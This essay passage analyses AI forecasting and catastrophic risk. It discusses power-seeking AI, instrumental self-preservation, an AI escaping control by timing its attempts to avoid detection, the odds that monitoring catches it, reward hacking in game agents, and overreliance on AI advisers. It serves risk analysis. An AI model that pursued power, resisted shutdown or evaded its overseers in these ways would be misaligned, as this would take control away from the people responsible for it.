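A superintelligent system would gain very little over the best human forecasters by being less biased. The superforecasters' estimated bias was −0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.30 to 0.12, so they may have had none. Their information was 0.60 out of 1, and their noise was 0.28, compared with 1.02 for untrained individuals. To clearly beat them, a system would mainly need better information and less noise. Even a superintelligence could not raise the information score to 1, because some of the missing information will not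 exist until the event is close.

Most of AI forecasters' current advantage over people therefore seems to come from capacity. They read more, in more languages, and can easily repeat the work. Kraishan's anchoring tests showed that they are biased too, and developers seem to have gained more by improving how the systems do research than by telling them how to reason. Nobody can say exactly how much of the advantage comes from capacity, partly because the BIN model counts some cognitive biases as noise.

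Freedom from bias could matter more when nobody has chosen the question in advance. The European intelligence services that thought Russia was bluffing in 2021 had plenty of information, and several of them made the same mistake, so averaging their views would not have helped much. A system that could notice and drop a bad starting assumption would have had an advantage over them, but no contest has yet tested this ability.

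## What better judgment would mean for catastrophic risk

Machine judgment could contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. A system with harmful goals might understand its situation better than its supervisors do and use that understanding to gain power they could not take back. This danger grows as the system's judgment improves. People might also hand decisions to a system because its answers look reasonable, even though its judgment is no better than theirs. That risk is greatest when the system's judgment is worse than it looks.

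### A system that understands more than its overseers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the kind of system that could escape human control. It has advanced capabilities, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It does agentic planning, meaning it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach its objectives. It also has strategic awareness, meaning its model shows fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power. AlphaGo plans its moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a good business plan on request isn't doing agentic planning unless it chooses its words to advance an objective of its own.

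Only the condition about capabilities requires the system to surpass people. To count as strategically aware, it would have to judge things like the effects of gaining more computing power about as well as a person could. Carlsmith's argument therefore doesn't depend on a machine making better sense of the world than people do, though the danger would be greater if one did.

Such a system might seek power whatever its goal was, because some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) calls this instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. Carlsmith thinks it makes losing control of an AI system different from an ordinary accident. Radioactive waste, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per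 cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent, though he calls these estimates subjective and unstable.

Better judgment could also make the danger harder to notice. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to make clumsy attempts to gain power, which would alert people to the problem. But a system that predicted the consequences of its actions more accurately would make fewer attempts that people could detect and stop. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that the system had become better at judging when to act.

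### From judgment to power

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control. One is strategising, the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. That is a far higher standard than matching ten professional forecasters, which the best bots did in 2026.

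A system with better judgment would gain control only if it also turned that judgment into better plans, found the resources to carry them out, and defeated opponents who have AI systems too.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that better judgment would produce much better long-term plans. They argue that the world is too chaotic for elaborate strategies, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. They expect AI's main advantage to be in work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as engineering. As evidence, they cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, yet the company heads earned three times as much.

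The Swedish figures are weak evidence, because pay is a poor measure of strategic success and it is hard to generalize from differences between people to a mind far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman also wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Their point about chaos still holds for plans that depend on a long chain of predictions, but a system could avoid such plans by hedging and correcting its course.

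Resources are a more serious obstacle. Carlsmith points out that a factory for advanced computer chips costs billions of dollars, and that many kinds of research need laboratories, workers and time, which are hard to hide. A system that knew how to make a better chip would still need people or machines to make it. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a more general objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. He says that brains grew enormously before humans appeared without giving any animal a comparable gain in power.

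Barak and Edelman argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more knowledge, not because he was smarter. This suggests that human power comes largely from accumulated knowledge and institutions. But an AI system could draw on both, by learning from what people have written and hiring people to do physical work.

The system's opponents would also have AI. Barak and Edelman imagine a competition between a company run entirely by AI and a company with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. If AI is mainly useful for engineering and research, both companies get most of the benefit. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a machine faces unaided humans, but it is weaker if the human side's AI tools share their opponent's harmful aims, or if waiting for human approval makes the human side too slow. Carlsmith expects laws and safety standards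 to tighten after serious incidents, but warns that competition may push companies to use risky systems anyway.

A small advantage in judgment could matter if a system used it many times. Suppose a system wins 52 per cent of a series of independent contests and stakes 4 per cent of its resources on each one. In each contest, the winner gains as much as the loser loses.

| Number of contests | Chance of winning more than half | Typical size of its resources at the end |
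|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 1.08 times the start |
| 1,000 | 89% | 2.2 times the start |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | About 3,000 times the start |

In practice, good opportunities run out. At the same pace, the Preseen developer who got rich on Kalshi would have had more than $100 billion after seven more months, but most of the easy money was gone. The contests also may not be independent, since a thousand decisions that all depend on the same false assumption could go wrong together.

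Repetition also helps the overseers. If each contest carries a 1 per cent chance that people discover what the system is doing and shut it down, the system has a 37 per cent chance of lasting through 100 contests and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting through 1,000. Imperfect monitoring can therefore protect well against a plan with many risky steps, as long as people can still shut the system down when they catch it.

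### Good judgment and good aims

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, even one as pointless as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If so, it is not safe to assume that a system with excellent judgment would see that harming people is wrong. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, describes this as an unspoken assumption about increasingly capable machines.

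Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain except on Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine could be more rational than people, in the sense of having more accurate beliefs, and still have terrible aims.

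The main objection is that moral understanding may be part of intelligence. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses an argument by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that a superintelligence could ask whether its goals are sensible, since people can, and should then recognise that filling the universe with paperclips isn't worthwhile. Dung replies that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goal without having any motive to change it. If it cares only about paperclips, changing its goal would usually mean fewer of them.

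People sometimes change their deepest goals, but Dung considers why a machine might not. One possibility is that its final goal would be like the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't give up after reflection.

Olle Häggström's version of the objection relies on three philosophical claims: that there are objective moral truths, that an intelligent being can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Together these seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgments motivate the people who make them.

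Dung answers with the case of an ethics professor who writes excellent papers but feels no motivation to behave well. Philosophers who think moral judgments always motivate the people who make them don't deny that she could exist, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgments. They could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then killed everyone, but that superintelligence would be no less dangerous.

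Dung's reply seems right, but it shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. Carlsmith notes that intelligence and good aims could still tend to go together. To show that they might not, Dung cites reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximise a score. Developers can choose almost any score, and some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could still choose any score when training a system to handle a wide range of real tasks. If they could not, broad competence might limit which goals a system could have.

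### Trusting a system too much

A system with no goals of its own could still contribute to a disaster if people relied on it too heavily. Pilditch calls this the Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap and illustrates it with a government organisation that has to forecast world politics. Its analysts find the task so hard that they turn to a language model. The model's forecasts sound plausible, and events rarely prove them clearly wrong, so the analysts begin to trust them. Managers then see little reason to pay for slower human forecasting, and the organisation gradually loses the people who could have spotted a bad forecast. Newer models win over the remaining doubters with advice that is more convincing but may be no more accurate. Other organisations adopt the models because they fear being left behind.

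By this stage, many governments share an adviser and could make the same mistake at once. In Pilditch's example, two neighbouring countries both receive advice to acquire the same land. Convinced of its value, neither backs down, and they go to war. Mistakes can also spread from one problem to another. A country that closes its borders against a pandemic that never comes may run short of food it used to import. Such shocks make the future harder to predict, so governments want even more help.

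Pilditch describes how the links could reinforce one another but doesn't measure how strong any of them is. Slow feedback is probably the most important. Suppose a system says it is 95 per cent sure of each forecast but is right only 85 per cent of the time. A trading firm that can check 500 forecasts in a month will see about 75 errors where it expected 25. A ministry that can check four a year will have checked only 20 after five years, and would expect one error among them if the system's confidence were justified. Even with the system's actual error rate, there is about an 18 per cent chance that the ministry will have seen no more than one.

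Both kinds of customer have begun to use AI forecasts. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (September 2026), one of Preseen's founders says hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. Mantic's co-founder says some customers use its system when making trading decisions, and that this is "probably already having a small impact" on markets. Mantic has also worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for new regulation. These are mostly companies' accounts of their own success. They show that organisations are using such forecasts, but not whether they rely on them too much.

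People sometimes defer too little to algorithms. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied made worse decisions because they overrode an algorithm too often. The forecasting contests of 2026 also weaken part of Pilditch's case, which he made before AI systems had caught up with top human forecasters. A ministry that now used one of the best systems to forecast the next few months might lose little accuracy. But officials could easily extend that trust to questions that no contest has scored, such as whether sanctions will work or which alliances will last 20 years.

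### How the danger depends on the quality of judgment

Pilditch points out that not knowing how well AI systems reason is dangerous, whatever the answer is. If they reason badly, people may fall into the trap he describes, and if they reason very well, they may also be capable of the long-term planning that would make harmful goals dangerous.

If a system had consistently better judgment than people, its users would make more accurate predictions by following its forecasts, and the main danger would come from its aims. A long record of correct forecasts would not show that it was safe, because a system with harmful goals would also need accurate beliefs to achieve them. If it were also efficient relative to its overseers, they could not count on spotting mistakes in its plans. They would need good evidence about its goals, or firm limits on what it could do, before relying on it.

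Erratic judgment would make it harder for a system to carry out long plans, but the system could still cause serious accidents, even if its judgment was usually better than a person's. Suppose an official's decisions cost a city an average of $10,000 each in avoidable losses. A machine's decisions cost $2,000 each, except for one in a thousand, which costs $20 million. The machine's average loss is about $22,000, more than twice the official's. A test of a few hundred decisions could easily miss a $20 million mistake. The city would be safer if it used the machine for advice and limited how much damage any single decision could do.

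If a system had about the same judgment as people but was overconfident, it would be more likely to mislead a government than to outwit it. It would then help a great deal if officials measured the system's accuracy by asking it for probabilities, recording them and comparing them with what happened. They could also keep some people forecasting without the system, so that not everyone would repeat its mistakes.

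### Disasters that better forecasts could prevent

The same improvement in judgment could help governments avoid catastrophes. Pilditch thinks using AI systems could do more good than harm if they came to reason better than people under uncertainty. The founders interviewed by The Straits Times mention decisions about which medical treatments to fund and how companies monitor risks.

A forecast can be valuable even if it is far from certain. Suppose an epidemic starts in one year out of ten, and costs a country $100 million if it is unprepared and nothing if it is prepared. Preparing costs $20 million a year, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of an epidemic is above 20 per cent. A government that knows only the average risk of 10 per cent will never prepare, and will lose an average of $10 million a year.

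A better forecaster might identify the one year in five when the risk is 40 per cent, with a risk of 2.5 per cent in the other years. If the government prepares only in the high-risk years, its average cost falls to $6 million a year: $4 million for preparation and $2 million for epidemics in the other years. The forecaster reduces the average cost by 40 per cent without ever saying that an epidemic is more likely than not.

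Governments would benefit from better forecasts only if they acted on them. In early 2022 the Ukrainian leadership rejected accurate warnings of a Russian invasion, so another accurate warning might not have changed its mind. A system with a published record of good forecasts might be harder to dismiss than an ally that hid its sources, though the record could also lead people to trust the system too much.

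Better forecasts would also help hostile governments. Preseen's co-founder told The Straits Times that he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. A more accurate estimate of Ukrainian resistance might have persuaded Putin not to attack, but a government could also use such forecasts to identify neighbours that would not fight back.
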